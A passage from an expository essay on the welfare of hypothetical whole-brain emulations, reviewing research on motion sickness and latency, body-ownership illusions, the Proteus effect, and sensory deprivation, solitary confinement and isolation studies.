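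William James reported in 1882 that people whose balance organs do not work seemed to be immune to motion sickness, and Oman calls them functionally immune. They also do not become dizzy when they watch a rotating scene, according to *Cybersickness Evaluation in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Fernández-Cañas, Ortiz-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025). This is hard for the postural theory to explain, because losing these organs makes people less steady, especially in the dark. Its defenders could reply that such people have learned to stay steady in other ways.

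Conflict theory can explain the immunity if the brain has learned to expect no signal from the inner ear, and so detects no mismatch when none arrives. But Oman's model doesn't predict the immunity independently, because he gave vestibular conflict a heavy weight on the grounds that these people are immune. Other kinds of conflict matter too. In his group's experiments, people wearing prism goggles eventually felt sick while writing or stacking cans at a desk, without moving their heads.

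Leaving out the balance organs would not necessarily protect an emulation, because a brain copied from a healthy person would still expect their signals. The organs' nerve fibres fire steadily even when the head is still, so silence would not feel like stillness, and a fault on one side alone could feel like violent spinning. A missing gravity signal would resemble weightlessness, which makes many astronauts sick.

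The two theories make different predictions about an emulation with perfectly matched senses and a badly fitting spinal cord. On Oman's account, it would feel sick only until it learned how its new legs responded. On the postural account, it would be at risk of sickness for as long as it stood unsteadily, and sitting down should help.

### Measuring the sickness

Most experiments use the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ), which asks people to rate 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). It has three subscales, for nausea, oculomotor symptoms (eye symptoms such as blurred vision) and disorientation. Each subscale adds up seven ratings, and five symptoms count towards two subscales. *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* (de Winkel, Talsma and Happee, 2022) gives the scoring formula, which multiplies the three sums by 9.54, 7.58 and 13.92 respectively.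 The total score is the combined unweighted sums multiplied by 3.74, with a maximum of 235.62.

Suppose a headset user reports moderate nausea (2) and slight general discomfort, eye strain and dizziness with her eyes open (1 each).

| Subscale | Ratings that count | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | nausea 2, discomfort 1 | 3 | 3 × 9.54 = 28.62 |
| Oculomotor | discomfort 1, eye strain 1 | 2 | 2 × 7.58 = 15.16 |
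| Disorientation | nausea 2, dizziness 1 | 3 | 3 × 13.92 = 41.76 |
| Total | | 8 | 8 × 3.74 = 29.92 |

There is no official cut-off, but Fernández-Cañas and colleagues say that researchers often treat a total above 20 as mild sickness and one above 40 as moderate to severe. These bands are unreliable without a score from before the session. In *A controlled trial of a co-designed virtual reality experience to support wellbeing*, 45 students averaged 30 before they put on a headset and 18 after a calm session. The woman in the example scored no higher than those students' average before their session.

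Fernández-Cañas and colleagues rate the evidence for two newer questionnaires, the CSQ-VR and the VRNQ, more highly than the evidence for the SSQ. All three would need changes for use with emulations. For example, four of the seven symptoms on the SSQ's nausea scale are sweating, salivation, burping and awareness of the stomach. An emulation whose body lacked sweat glands and a working gut would score zero on all four, even if it felt very sick.

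### Latency and variation in latency

Headsets always show the world slightly late. If a wearer turns her head at 100 degrees a second and the picture lags by 50 milliseconds, it will be 5 degrees behind, although her inner ear senses the turn almost at once. *Cybersickness in Head-Mounted Displays* attributes headset sickness to this gap between the orientations of the physical and virtual heads, which changes as the head speeds up and slows down.

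Stauffert, Niebling and Latoschik (2020), in *Latency and Cybersickness*, reviewed 11 experiments in which researchers deliberately varied the delay. More delay usually meant more sickness. In two of the experiments, with 14 and 30 participants, people turned their heads at six delays from 5 to 212 milliseconds, and sickness increased with delay. Another found that delay caused no sickness in people who kept their heads still, which makes sense because delay creates a mismatch between head movement and image only when the head moves. The main exception added delays of up to 300 milliseconds and found no clear effect. Its participants moved their heads a great deal, and Stauffert and colleagues suggest that this made them sick enough to hide any effect of the delay.

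There is no agreed threshold for how much delay causes simulator sickness. *Effects of End-to-end Latency on User Experience* (Caserman, Martinussen and Göbel, 2019) cites work that found sickness and unsteadiness at delays above 40 milliseconds, and a study that found no symptoms even above 350 milliseconds. The experiments used different tasks and equipment, and the review records whether sickness increased but not by how much. Forty milliseconds is therefore a cautious design limit for a headset, and it is unknown how much sickness another 20 milliseconds would add.

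Irregular delays also cause sickness. In an experiment with 45 people, occasional spikes in latency did so, yet almost half the participants did not notice the variation. An emulation that reported no lag could therefore still be sick from it. In a study of 120 people, a delay that rose and fell caused more sickness than a constant one. In a second study of the same size, a delay that varied on a five-second cycle caused more sickness than one on a one-second cycle. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the size or the frequency of the variation matters more. On Oman's model, irregular delay should be especially hard to get used to, because the brain has no stable rule to learn.

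Cybersickness remains a problem in recent work. Perez, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to manage human factors in mixed reality helicopter pilot training*, still list it among the conditions that can impair pilots who train in headsets. *Visual Factors in Cybersickness* (2025) reviews basic features of the image but not latency. *How Early Can You Tell?* (2026) acknowledges that no single theory fully explains cybersickness. It lists remedies such as narrowing the field of view, darkening its edges and adding a fixed object to look at, but these often make the virtual world less immersive.

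### What an emulation can avoid

A headset controls what its wearer sees, but her inner ears still sense the movements of her real head. This mismatch is the main cause of headset sickness. An emulation has only a simulated head, so the software can avoid the mismatch by computing both sight and balance from that head's movement and delivering them together. Sandberg and Bostrom say that balance signals depend only on the fluid in the semicircular canals and the effect of gravity on the otolith organs, and that they need a minuscule amount of computing compared with the other senses.

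Early developers might still get this wrong, because the game engines that Sandberg and Bostrom thought were probably already adequate supply only sight and sound. De Winkel and colleagues combined 41 studies of driving simulators and found that sickness fell as the visuals became more realistic, but perhaps not in simulators that stay still. Realistic visuals of motion can strengthen the expectation of a push that never comes. Developers should therefore get balance working before they work on realistic scenery. With both in place, realism need not cause discomfort. Weech, Kenny and Barnett-Cowan (2019), in *Presence and Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Are Negatively Related*, found that people who feel more strongly that they are "there" in a virtual world tend to be less sick, although this is a correlation.

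Matching the senses would not prevent all motion sickness. De Winkel and colleagues separate sickness caused by false or missing cues from sickness that the real vehicle would also have caused. A perfect simulation of a ferry in a storm would make an emulation seasick, just as the real ferry would. One hypothesis is that people evolved to vomit when their senses disagree because poisons also make the senses disagree. If so, nausea is useless to an emulation that cannot be poisoned, and the programmer might as well prevent it by simulating a calmer sea.

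### Causes that remain

The brain, body and environment programs may get out of sync. Delays in current systems often cluster around several values, and *Latency and Cybersickness* suggests that this happens when parts of a system run in separate loops. An emulator with three programs would be prone to the same fault. If the environment program missed an update while the brain model kept running, the emulated woman would turn her head and see the room move with her, then jump.

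In a wholly simulated world, pausing the brain model until all its next inputs are ready would prevent sickness from delayed feedback. No subjective time passes during a pause, so the emulation does not notice it. The emulation would run more slowly whenever the computer fell behind, which might inconvenience anyone talking to it from outside.

Programmers should copy the original body's nerve delays and add no further delay. In a living body, a signal from the foot takes some tens of milliseconds to reach the brain, and the brain's predictions allow for that, so a signal delivered instantly would arrive earlier than the brain expects.

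Sudden relocation, such as moving an emulation instantly from a bedroom to a beach, is a different problem. The balance organs do not detect location or steady speed, so a jump that kept the body's posture and motion the same would not disturb their signals. A jump from lying down to standing would abruptly change the signals from the otoliths, muscles and skin, even though the emulation had made no attempt to move. Even a change in sight alone may be unpleasant. Oman reports that astronauts can feel sick when the ceiling suddenly seems to become the floor, although nothing has moved. Letting the emulation close its eyes first, or walk through a door, would probably be kinder.

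A robot body presents the hardest case because the real world cannot be paused while signals travel. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) point out in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that the computer running an emulation can be far from its body, since electronic links can carry the signals between them. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a robot 4,000 kilometres away would add at least 40 milliseconds to every round trip, before any processing. Running the emulation faster would make the same delay feel longer, and delayed feedback can also weaken the feeling that a body is one's own.

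Headset thresholds do not apply directly to an emulation controlling a distant robot. A headset delays sight but not balance, whereas signals from the robot's cameras and balance sensors would arrive late together. They would agree with each other but lag behind the brain's prediction. On Reason's and Oman's accounts, this could still make the emulation sick, though it would not if sickness came from disagreement between the eyes and inner ear. Headset experiments cannot settle this because a headset cannot delay signals from its wearer's inner ear. The closest evidence is a 1988 study in which 54 people drove a simulator with added delays of up to 340 milliseconds. Delay in the picture mattered more than delay in the physical motion, but the drivers still felt their own head movements immediately.

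### Whether an emulation would adapt

Most people who get seasick recover within a few days at sea, although a minority never do. Headset users also tend to improve with practice, and *How Virtual Reality Technology Has Changed Our Lives* lists familiarity with virtual reality as a factor in how sick people get. An emulation should be able to adapt in the same way if its makers have modelled the changes in neural connections that learning depends on. Without those changes, it could not revise its predictions, just as Eon's fly cannot, and a constant fault might make it sick indefinitely.

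No one knows how long adaptation would take. Oman says his model can imitate the process but not predict it. People also differ in how easily they become sick. Fernández-Cañas and colleagues describe a questionnaire that estimates a person's susceptibility from factors such as earlier motion sickness and migraine. An emulation's makers could give it to the person before the scan. An emulation restored to a state from before it adapted would go through the sickness again.

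Adaptation also causes problems when conditions improve. Sailors sometimes feel the land rocking when they come ashore, because they have learned to expect a moving deck. An emulation used to a robot that responds late would likewise find a prompt one strange at first. Removing a long-standing delay would probably cause a second bout of sickness, which the operator might lessen by shortening the delay a few milliseconds at a time.

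## How far a mind can accept a different body

An emulation may wake in a body unlike the one it remembers, even if all its signals agree and arrive on time. Its makers might have only a standard body to offer, or the emulation might ask for a different one, such as a younger body or one with wings. Psychologists have studied what makes a body feel like one's own mainly by using illusions that make people feel a fake hand or body is theirs.

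### Four parts of having a body

Longo and Haggard (2012) review evidence that the experience of having a body has separate components, four of which matter here. Body ownership is the feeling that a body or body part is one's own. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing its movements. Self-location is the feeling of being in a particular place. The body schema is an unconscious model of the body's size, shape and position, which the brain uses to guide movement.

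Body ownership, agency, self-location and the body schema can each fail while the others hold. *Bodily boundaries and beyond* (Lenggenhager, Ho and Millière, 2020) discusses body integrity dysphoria, in which otherwise healthy people feel that part of their body does not belong to them, though they can still move it normally. People with an anarchic hand, which sometimes follows brain damage, lose agency. The hand grabs things against their wishes, though they usually still recognise it as theirs. In an out-of-body experience, self-location fails, and people may feel that they are looking down at their own body from the ceiling. The body schema can fail in everyday situations. A woman wearing a large rucksack in a shop may knock things off the shelves when she turns, because her brain has not yet allowed for the extra depth.

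An emulation that says its new arm feels like its own could therefore still keep missing the cup.

### Fake hands

In the original rubber-hand experiment, published in 1998, ten people sat with their left arm hidden behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber arm on the table. Experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with paintbrushes at the same time for ten minutes. Participants seemed to feel the brush they could see, and eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as their own.

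In a second experiment, people closed their eyes and slid their right index finger under the table until it seemed level with the left one. Their reaches shifted by an average of 23 millimetres towards the rubber hand after matching strokes, and 13 millimetres away from it after strokes slightly out of step. Psychologists call this change in felt position proprioceptive drift. People reported the illusion for 42 per cent of the session with matching strokes and 7 per cent with mismatched ones.

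Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, describe the illusion as an inference about causes. The brain has to decide whether the hand it sees and the hand it feels are the same hand. In the language of probability:

odds of one hand after the strokes = odds beforehand × (probability of these signals from one hand ÷ probability of these signals from two)

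In the rubber hand illusion, people are more likely to feel that a fake hand is their own if it lies where their own hand could be, and more likely still if the strokes they see on it match the strokes they feel. Most people feel the illusion within 10 to 15 seconds, and most lose it if the seen and felt strokes are more than about 300 milliseconds apart. People with a less precise sense of where their arm is should be more susceptible, because they are less likely to notice the distance between the real hand and the fake one.

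An emulation should accept a simulated hand more easily than participants in rubber-hand experiments accepted a rubber one. Their real hands kept sending signals from a slightly different place than the rubber hand they saw, whereas an emulation has no second hand to send conflicting signals.

### Fake bodies

Similar methods work on whole bodies. In *Video ergo sum* (Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues, 2007), people wearing headsets saw an image of their own back two metres in front of them. When experimenters stroked their real backs and the image showed the strokes at the same moment, participants felt as if the body in front was their own. Asked later to walk back to where they had been standing, they stopped too far forward, towards the image.

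The size of this shift varies. *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies* reports an average shift of 11.7 centimetres towards a virtual body after matching strokes and 1.3 centimetres after mismatched ones. A second study in the paper, using a different virtual-reality technique, found no significant effect. In *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, Pomés and Slater (2013) describe a dispute over whether people really feel ownership of a body they see from behind or only recognise themselves, as they would on a security camera.

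Petkova and Ehrsson (2008), in *If I Were You*, fixed two cameras where a mannequin's eyes would be and sent the pictures to a participant's headset, so that a participant looking down saw the mannequin's body instead of their own. An experimenter stroked both abdomens with a rod for two minutes. When the strokes matched, people reported feeling that the mannequin's body was theirs. In a second experiment, with ten people, a knife moving across the mannequin's abdomen raised participants' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, more after matching strokes than after mismatched ones.

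Petkova and Ehrsson then put the cameras on an experimenter's head and had 20 participants shake hands with her, so that they saw their own bodies from her position. When the two squeezed hands in sync, participants reacted more strongly to a knife near the experimenter's wrist than to one near their own, although they could clearly see their own arm.

Those experiments changed only one factor at a time, but *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality* (Slater, Spanlang and colleagues, 2010) varied three. Twenty-four men saw a virtual room either through the eyes of a seated girl or from a position beside her. The girl's head either followed the man's head movements or did not, and a virtual woman stroked the girl's shoulder either in time with touches on the man's shoulder or out of time. After about seven minutes, the view rose to the ceiling and the woman slapped the girl.

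Seeing through the girl's eyes had the largest effect. Men who had done so reported more ownership of her body, and their heart rates slowed more sharply at the slap, a sign of distress. Matching touch raised some of the questionnaire scores but did not affect heart rate, and matching head movements made little difference. With three factors and 24 men, each combination had only about three participants, so the study is stronger evidence that viewpoint matters than that touch and head movements do not.

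### Limits of viewpoint, posture and shape

Viewpoint places a fairly strict limit on which bodies a mind can accept as its own. *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* describes an experiment in which moving a virtual body 40 centimetres to the viewer's left was enough to prevent full-body ownership. An emulation that steered its body from above, as a player steers a video game character, might control the body well without feeling that it was inside it.

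A fake hand also has to look like a hand and lie at a believable angle, although people tolerate some odd arrangements. *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* cites an experiment in which people still felt ownership after virtual reality swapped their left and right hands.

For whole bodies, Petkova and Ehrsson found that stroking a mannequin-sized green box in time with the participant's body did not produce the illusion of owning the box, and concluded that people can accept only human-like bodies. That conclusion may be too strong, because an earlier experiment reported a skin response when experimenters threatened a tabletop that they had stroked in time with a hidden hand. *Illusory body ownership of an invisible body* describes an experiment in which participants saw only gloves and socks that moved with them, and seemed to fill in the rest of the body.

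A body's size has little effect on whether people accept it as their own. In *Being Barbie*, people accepted bodies from the size of a doll up to four metres tall. Those in the doll's body mostly felt that the world was giant, not that they were tiny. An emulation given a small body to save space might therefore feel normal-sized but find the objects around it enormous.

### Tails and extra thumbs

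The brain has no commands for a limb it never had, so experimenters have people control the new limb by moving another part of the body. In one virtual-reality experiment, 32 people controlled a body with a long tail. The tail followed hip movements for half of them and moved at random for the rest. Those who could control the tail felt more ownership of the whole body and performed better at a task that used the tail. People who felt ownership were also more anxious when something threatened the virtual body.

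The Third Thumb is a robotic thumb worn beside the little finger and controlled by pressing with the big toes. People who trained with it for several days learned to do two-handed jobs with one hand, and the thumb came to feel more like part of their body. Brain scans suggested a small drawback, because the activity patterns for their natural fingers had become less distinct from one another.

Neither device gave people a new limb they could move independently. Someone who moves a tail with her hips cannot easily hold her hips still while the tail moves. An emulation's makers could connect an extra limb to some other pattern of brain activity, but the emulation would still have to learn to produce that pattern without disturbing whatever else it was doing.

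Animal bodies raise a further problem, which Linssen and Lemmens illustrate with a snake and a crow. Slithering and flapping depend on rhythm-generating circuits in the lower brain and spinal cord, but humans have circuits for walking. Linssen and Lemmens suggest exchanging these circuits along with the body but admit this is speculative.

### Whether suggestion explains the illusions

People in these experiments can often guess what is supposed to happen. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, argue that such expectations produce at least some of the rubber-hand illusion. In their view, participants can report the illusion honestly, because some people can make themselves feel what a situation seems to call for without noticing. Psychologists measure this ability as hypnotisability.

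Lush's team tested 353 people. For each extra point on a hypnotisability scale from 0 to 5, agreement with statements describing the illusion rose by 0.57 on a scale from −3 to +3. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in these ratings. The team also tried to change people's expectations by telling some of them that mismatched strokes would work better, but this had no reliable effect on what they expected, so the study could not show that expectation causes the illusion.

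Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. More hypnotisable people also gave higher ratings after mismatched strokes, and subtracting those ratings removed the relationship between hypnotisability and the illusion. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of participants reported the illusion.

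In their reply to this reanalysis, Lush and Seth (2022) object that subtraction does not remove the effect of expectation, because people expect a stronger illusion from matching strokes. They argue that highly hypnotisable people respond to that expectation by feeling the illusion, while others may just tick the expected answer. They add that people agree much more readily that they felt touch on the rubber hand than that the hand was theirs. Their model predicts clear agreement about ownership only for the most hypnotisable 31 per cent.

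Slater and Ehrsson analysed the same data and found that matching strokes produced higher ratings and more drift at every level of hypnotisability. The timing of the strokes was two to three times as important as the other factors, and the expectations people stated beforehand explained very little. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, similarly found that timing made about the same difference to 21 highly hypnotisable people as to 19 others, although the highly hypnotisable group felt more ownership.

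Skin responses and drift cannot settle whether suggestion explains the illusion, because Lush and Seth report that people expect the usual results on those measures too. Slater and Ehrsson cite experiments in which neurons in monkeys' premotor and parietal cortex responded to a fake hand partly as if it were the animal's own. Those results are harder to attribute to suggestion, because monkeys are unlikely to have known what the experimenters expected. The timing of the signals is probably the main cause of the illusion, with suggestion strengthening people's reports of it by an amount that varies from person to person.

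A newly woken emulation that is asked how its new body feels may say it feels fine because it depends entirely on its makers and knows what they hope to hear. How the question is asked can also change the answer. *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* describes a study in which people who gave a detailed interview about the rubber hand reported more ownership than people who only filled in a questionnaire.

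### Linssen and Lemmens's argument

Linssen and Lemmens argue that an emulation will always need a body, because higher thought cannot exist without the brain structures that control one. A body keeps the brain alive and connects it to the world, and uploading removes the first need but not the second. They argue that the brain areas that sense and move the body are too entangled with those for planning, language and judgement to separate. Orderly maps of the body and its surroundings appear even in regions that handle abstract thought, and people use physical experience to understand abstract ideas, as in saying that prices are going up.

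The last step does not follow, because a complete scan would copy all those structures whether or not anyone then connected them to a body. Their evidence shows that engineers could not remove the sensory and motor areas and still have a mind that can think, but not that an emulated adult who already understands "up" would stop understanding it without legs. The good reasons to give an emulation a body come from what its life would be like without one.

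Linssen and Lemmens also argue that an emulation can have many bodies. The brain only receives nerve impulses, so an operator could redirect them from one body to another at will. They expect a trained brain to adjust "almost instantaneously", as it does when a person picks up a familiar tool. They point to people who operate a robot through its camera, feel present where it is and react physically when someone holds the robot over a cliff.

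Finally, they argue that every body confines its owner, because it can sense only some things and move only in some ways. A clumsy body, or a narrow choice of bodies, could produce "a type of claustrophobia". This is plausible but untested, and it probably depends on what the emulation has experienced before. An emulation that had spent a year flying might find an ordinary human body cramped, even though the original person never did. Other people limit the choice too, since expressing an emotion by a change of scent works only if others can smell it.

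### Whether adaptation would be nearly instant

Linssen and Lemmens partly contradict themselves, because they also say that new ways of sensing and acting take practice and that nobody can simply plug in a skill. Both claims could be true, because the components of bodily experience may adapt at different speeds. People can start to feel ownership of a fake hand in seconds, but the body schema may need much longer to learn how a new body moves. People wearing goggles that invert their vision take days to move around competently. The brain's maps of the original body would probably also persist after a change of body, since they stay stable for years after an amputation.

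Even quick acceptance of a different body is not assured. Studies of the illusion usually last minutes, and *After a Hand Was Lent* builds on a finding that the feeling of owning a rubber hand weakens after two minutes of passively watching it. It gives an expected non-response rate of 10 to 40 per cent. A volunteer who dislikes the mannequin's body can also take off the headset, whereas an emulation may have no other body to return to.

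Some people never come to accept a body that sends all the normal signals. Body integrity dysphoria usually begins in childhood and can last for decades. Many transgender people feel lasting distress about the sex characteristics of the only body they have ever had. We can therefore infer little about whether a man would be content to live in a girl's body from the fact that a group of men accepted one for seven minutes.

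A lasting failure to accept a new body might feel like depersonalisation. People with this condition feel detached from their bodies, thoughts or actions, as if they were watching themselves from outside or moving like a robot. They know that the feeling is not literally true, but many find it very distressing, and it can persist for years. Their senses usually work normally, so wrong signals from the body do not fully explain the condition. But people with inner ear diseases report such feelings more often than healthy people do, and stimulating the balance organs can bring them on briefly. A persistent fault in an emulation's balance signals might therefore make it feel unreal as well as sick. Its makers should ask about detachment as well as ownership, because an emulation could say that the body was its own and still feel detached from it.

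Artificial limbs are the closest everyday example of a permanent replacement. They can produce the same brief illusion as a rubber hand. Bownds (2008) describes an experiment in which researchers touched amputees' stumps and an artificial hand at the same time, and the amputees felt the touch on the artificial hand. Suggestion may partly explain this too, since *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation* found that expectation can make amputees report touch in a missing limb.

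Evidence from long-term prosthesis use is more mixed. Many people who lose an arm give up their prosthesis because it is heavy, uncomfortable or not much help. Regular users become skilful, but scans suggest that their brains represent the prosthesis as distinct from both a hand and an ordinary tool. Most prostheses provide very little sensation, so an emulation would probably accept a fully sensitive simulated arm more completely.

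### How a body changes behaviour

A body can also influence how its owner acts. Linssen and Lemmens cite Yee and Bailenson's experiments on what became known as the Proteus effect, in which people behave as they would expect someone with their avatar's appearance to behave. People with attractive avatars stood closer to a stranger and told the stranger more about themselves. People with tall avatars bargained harder over money than people with short ones.

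The effect has held up moderately well. A later meta-analysis of 46 experiments found a small to medium average effect, though results vary between studies. Participants may also guess how a tall or elderly character ought to behave and play along. Slater and Ehrsson cite work in which the skin colour of a virtual body changed people's scores on tests of implicit racial bias, but similar experiments have not all found the same result.

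Nearly all this research measured behaviour during a short session or just after it. Nobody knows whether the effect would fade over months in the same body or become part of an emulation's character. If it lasted, an employer could get emulated workers to ask for a little less by giving them short bodies, and the workers might not notice why.

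## Sensory deprivation, monotony and life in a virtual world

An emulation that feels at home in its body can still live in a bad environment. A dark, silent room gives it too little stimulation. A room with a steady white glow and a constant hum gives it plenty of light and sound but no variety. A deserted island with perfect beaches gives it no company. Even a lively virtual town may give its residents too little meaningful activity if every job is make-work and nothing they do has lasting results.

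The complaint that a virtual world is not real is separate from these four faults, since a real prison cell can have all of them and a virtual town might have none. Psychologists have studied the four faults, though usually several at once, while mostly philosophers have discussed unreality.

### The McGill cubicles

The best-known experiments on monotony began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal, under the psychologist Donald Hebb. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* told readers that the research concerned practical problems, such as radar operators missing blips after watching their screens for hours. According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, funders of such research wanted to study "brainwashing" but did not admit it at first.

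*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes an experiment in which researchers paid male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a small, lit cubicle. The students wore translucent masks that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. Fans and an air conditioner covered other sounds. The 13 students in Doane's main group agreed to stay for three to six days but could leave whenever they liked.

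Nine of the students saw things that were not there, starting after an average of about 31 hours. The visions usually began as lights or wallpaper-like patterns, and some developed into objects or whole scenes. The students had little control over what they saw. One who was asked to see a bottle of beer saw an empty bottle upside down. When the masks came off, flat floors seemed to curve and the room shimmered, though most of these effects passed within 20 minutes.

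Doane also had four men wear the mask outside the cubicle, without the cuffs. They walked about, talked and listened to the radio. Two still hallucinated, one for the first time while out on a walk. The sample is very small, but it suggests that company and activity do not make up for a lack of visual variety.

Unvarying light may be worse than darkness. Doane put five men who were hallucinating persistently into complete darkness. Their hallucinations grew more vivid for a few minutes and then faded, and in three of the men they disappeared within two hours. Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, reports that a week of unvarying light and noise slowed people's brain waves more than a week of darkness and silence did.

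Other laboratories could not reproduce all of McGill's findings. Zubek's group at the University of Manitoba isolated people for up to 14 days, and neither they nor several other teams found that rooms appeared warped. But about a third of volunteers still quit early, whether they had signed up for 2, 4, 7 or 14 days. If discomfort simply built up with time, more people should have quit the longer experiments, although those may have attracted hardier volunteers.

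Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) ran a much larger study for the US Army, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*. They randomly assigned 176 volunteer soldiers to four days alone in a dark, quiet cubicle and an equal number to light duties on the base. More than a third of the cubicle group asked to leave early. Many in this group had planned to exercise, and were free to, but few did. The men lay on the bed, became more restless each day and had great difficulty putting any plan into action.

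The soldiers later rated how they had felt on a scale from 0 ("wonderful") to above 90 (extreme fear). The cubicle group averaged about 50, close to "indifferent", and the men outside averaged about 24. Half the cubicle group would have volunteered again, compared with seven in eight of the men outside.

Some people found isolation much harder than the average participant did. Zubek describes a study that measured adrenaline in the urine of 31 isolated men. The 18 who finished had about the same levels as people living normally, but levels rose sharply in those who gave up after the second day. A world that most emulations could tolerate might therefore be unbearable for a few, who might have no way to quit.

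### Expectation, and hallucinations after sight loss

Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that sensory deprivation experiments had themselves led people to expect something terrible. They left 20 male students alone for four hours in an ordinary, well-lit room with a desk, two chairs, a sandwich and some optional sums. The students could walk around and hear traffic and birdsong.

For ten of the participants, the experimenter wore a white coat, asked about their medical history beside a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", had them sign a release form and showed them a red alarm button. The other ten were told they were a comparison group and could knock on the window to get out.

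The group with the alarm button reported more symptoms, including wavering walls and blank periods, and one man pressed the button. The group differed from the others in the expected direction on 13 of 14 test measures, though only six differences passed a lenient test of significance. Orne and Scheibe note that they had not deprived anyone of sensation, so they could not say how much expectation had contributed to the McGill results. But they found that warnings alone could make an ordinary room unpleasant. If an emulation hears that early emulations often go mad in their first week, that warning may make its own first week worse.

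Later experiments suggest that deprivation itself contributes to distorted perceptions. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, tested 36 people in a secluded office and in a room without light or sound. Distorted perceptions increased slightly in the office and more in the deprivation room. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* concludes that such reports reflect real changes in perception, not merely a readiness to report them. But people can tell a dark, silent room from an office, so their expectations may still have differed.

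People who lose their sight can hallucinate without prompting from an experimenter. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with poor eyesight but no mental illness see patterns, faces or small figures. In 1996, Dutch researchers found it in 60 of 505 patients with impaired sight, and most of the 60 were not distressed by what they saw. In 2004, another team blindfolded 13 healthy volunteers for five days. Ten had visual hallucinations, usually after the first day. They were not otherwise isolated, and they knew the visions were unreal.

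Expectation is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of the hallucinations. Expectation may have more influence on whether people find them frightening. Myers and colleagues found that control soldiers who spent a brief period in the dark saw as much, and as vividly, as the cubicle soldiers. The visions sometimes terrified men who could not stop them and had nothing else to look at.

### Why an hour in a flotation tank is pleasant

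In a flotation tank, a person floats effortlessly in warm, very salty water, usually for an hour, in darkness and near silence. In 2018 Justin Feinstein's team in Oklahoma reported that 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders felt much less anxious after a single session. The study did not compare flotation with another treatment, so participants' expectation of feeling better may have contributed to the result. A 2005 meta-analysis of 27 flotation studies also found benefits in the studies that had control groups.

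These tanks were developed from one that the neuroscientist John Lilly used in the 1950s. His subjects hung in water wearing a blacked-out breathing mask and tried not to move. Zubek puts the limit of endurance at about eight hours. A modern floater chooses to float, expects to enjoy it, knows when it will end and can open the lid. In an Australian experiment that Zubek cites, people coped with immersion when the experimenter told them how much time had passed.

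An emulation might therefore enjoy retreating to a dark, silent room, as long as it controlled the door and could see a clock.

### Solitary confinement

*Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* discusses flotation alongside solitary confinement, but prisoners, unlike people in flotation tanks, cannot leave when they choose. People in solitary typically spend 22 hours or more a day alone in a cell. They have light and noise, and often books or a television, so they lack company, useful activity and control more than they lack sensory stimulation.

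In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners in Massachusetts, many of whom reported panic, distorted perceptions and extreme sensitivity to noise. The prisoners were suing over their conditions, so they had reason to emphasise the harm, although Grassian thought they tended to play it down. His study had no comparison group.

Records from New York City's jails cover far more people, with nearly 245,000 admissions between 2010 and 2013. Seven per cent of these admissions included time in solitary, but the people in that group committed 53 per cent of the acts of self-harm. Jails are more likely to put people in solitary who are already disturbed or who break rules, and some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of solitary. The link between solitary and self-harm remained after researchers adjusted for serious mental illness, age, ethnicity and length of stay, but such adjustments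 cannot remove every difference between the groups.

A Colorado study seemed to contradict this. It followed about 250 men for a year and found that those in solitary did not, on average, deteriorate more than other prisoners. Critics replied that many of the men had been in punishment cells before their first test, so the study could have missed early harm. Some men in the comparison group also spent time in isolation during the year.

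Random assignment would remove the selection problem. In a Canadian experiment published in 1972, half of 20 prisoner volunteers spent a week in solitary, during which their brain waves slowed. But because they had agreed to it and knew when it would end, the experiment left out the compulsion and uncertainty that probably make solitary much worse. *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron* describes how Cameron, a psychiatrist, kept some people in sensory deprivation for up to 35 days, compared with six at most in Hebb's research. He also used drugs and hypnosis, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the deprivation.

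The evidence justifies treating long, involuntary isolation as dangerous, especially for people who are already unwell, but it is too confounded to show how many days an average person can bear.

### Long missions with a crew

People on practice space missions have company and work but little variety. In Mars-500, six men lived in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. All six finished, but they became less active as the months passed, and one reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weekly questionnaires. The crew reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. Emulations living together might similarly get on with their neighbours but resent the operators who control their world.

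The crew had a purpose and an end date, and the organisers had selected them carefully, so it would be unfair to compare them directly with the students and soldiers who quit after a few days. Still, their experience suggests that company and worthwhile work can make a monotonous place bearable for well over a year.

Soviet experiments that Zubek describes give some evidence about the effect of social contact alone. People who spent 15 days in a chamber with no communication produced more 17-ketosteroids, which are by-products of hormones, including some from the adrenal glands, while people who could exchange some messages with the experimenters did not. If this holds more widely, even limited contact with other people could help an isolated emulation.

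### Enriched cages

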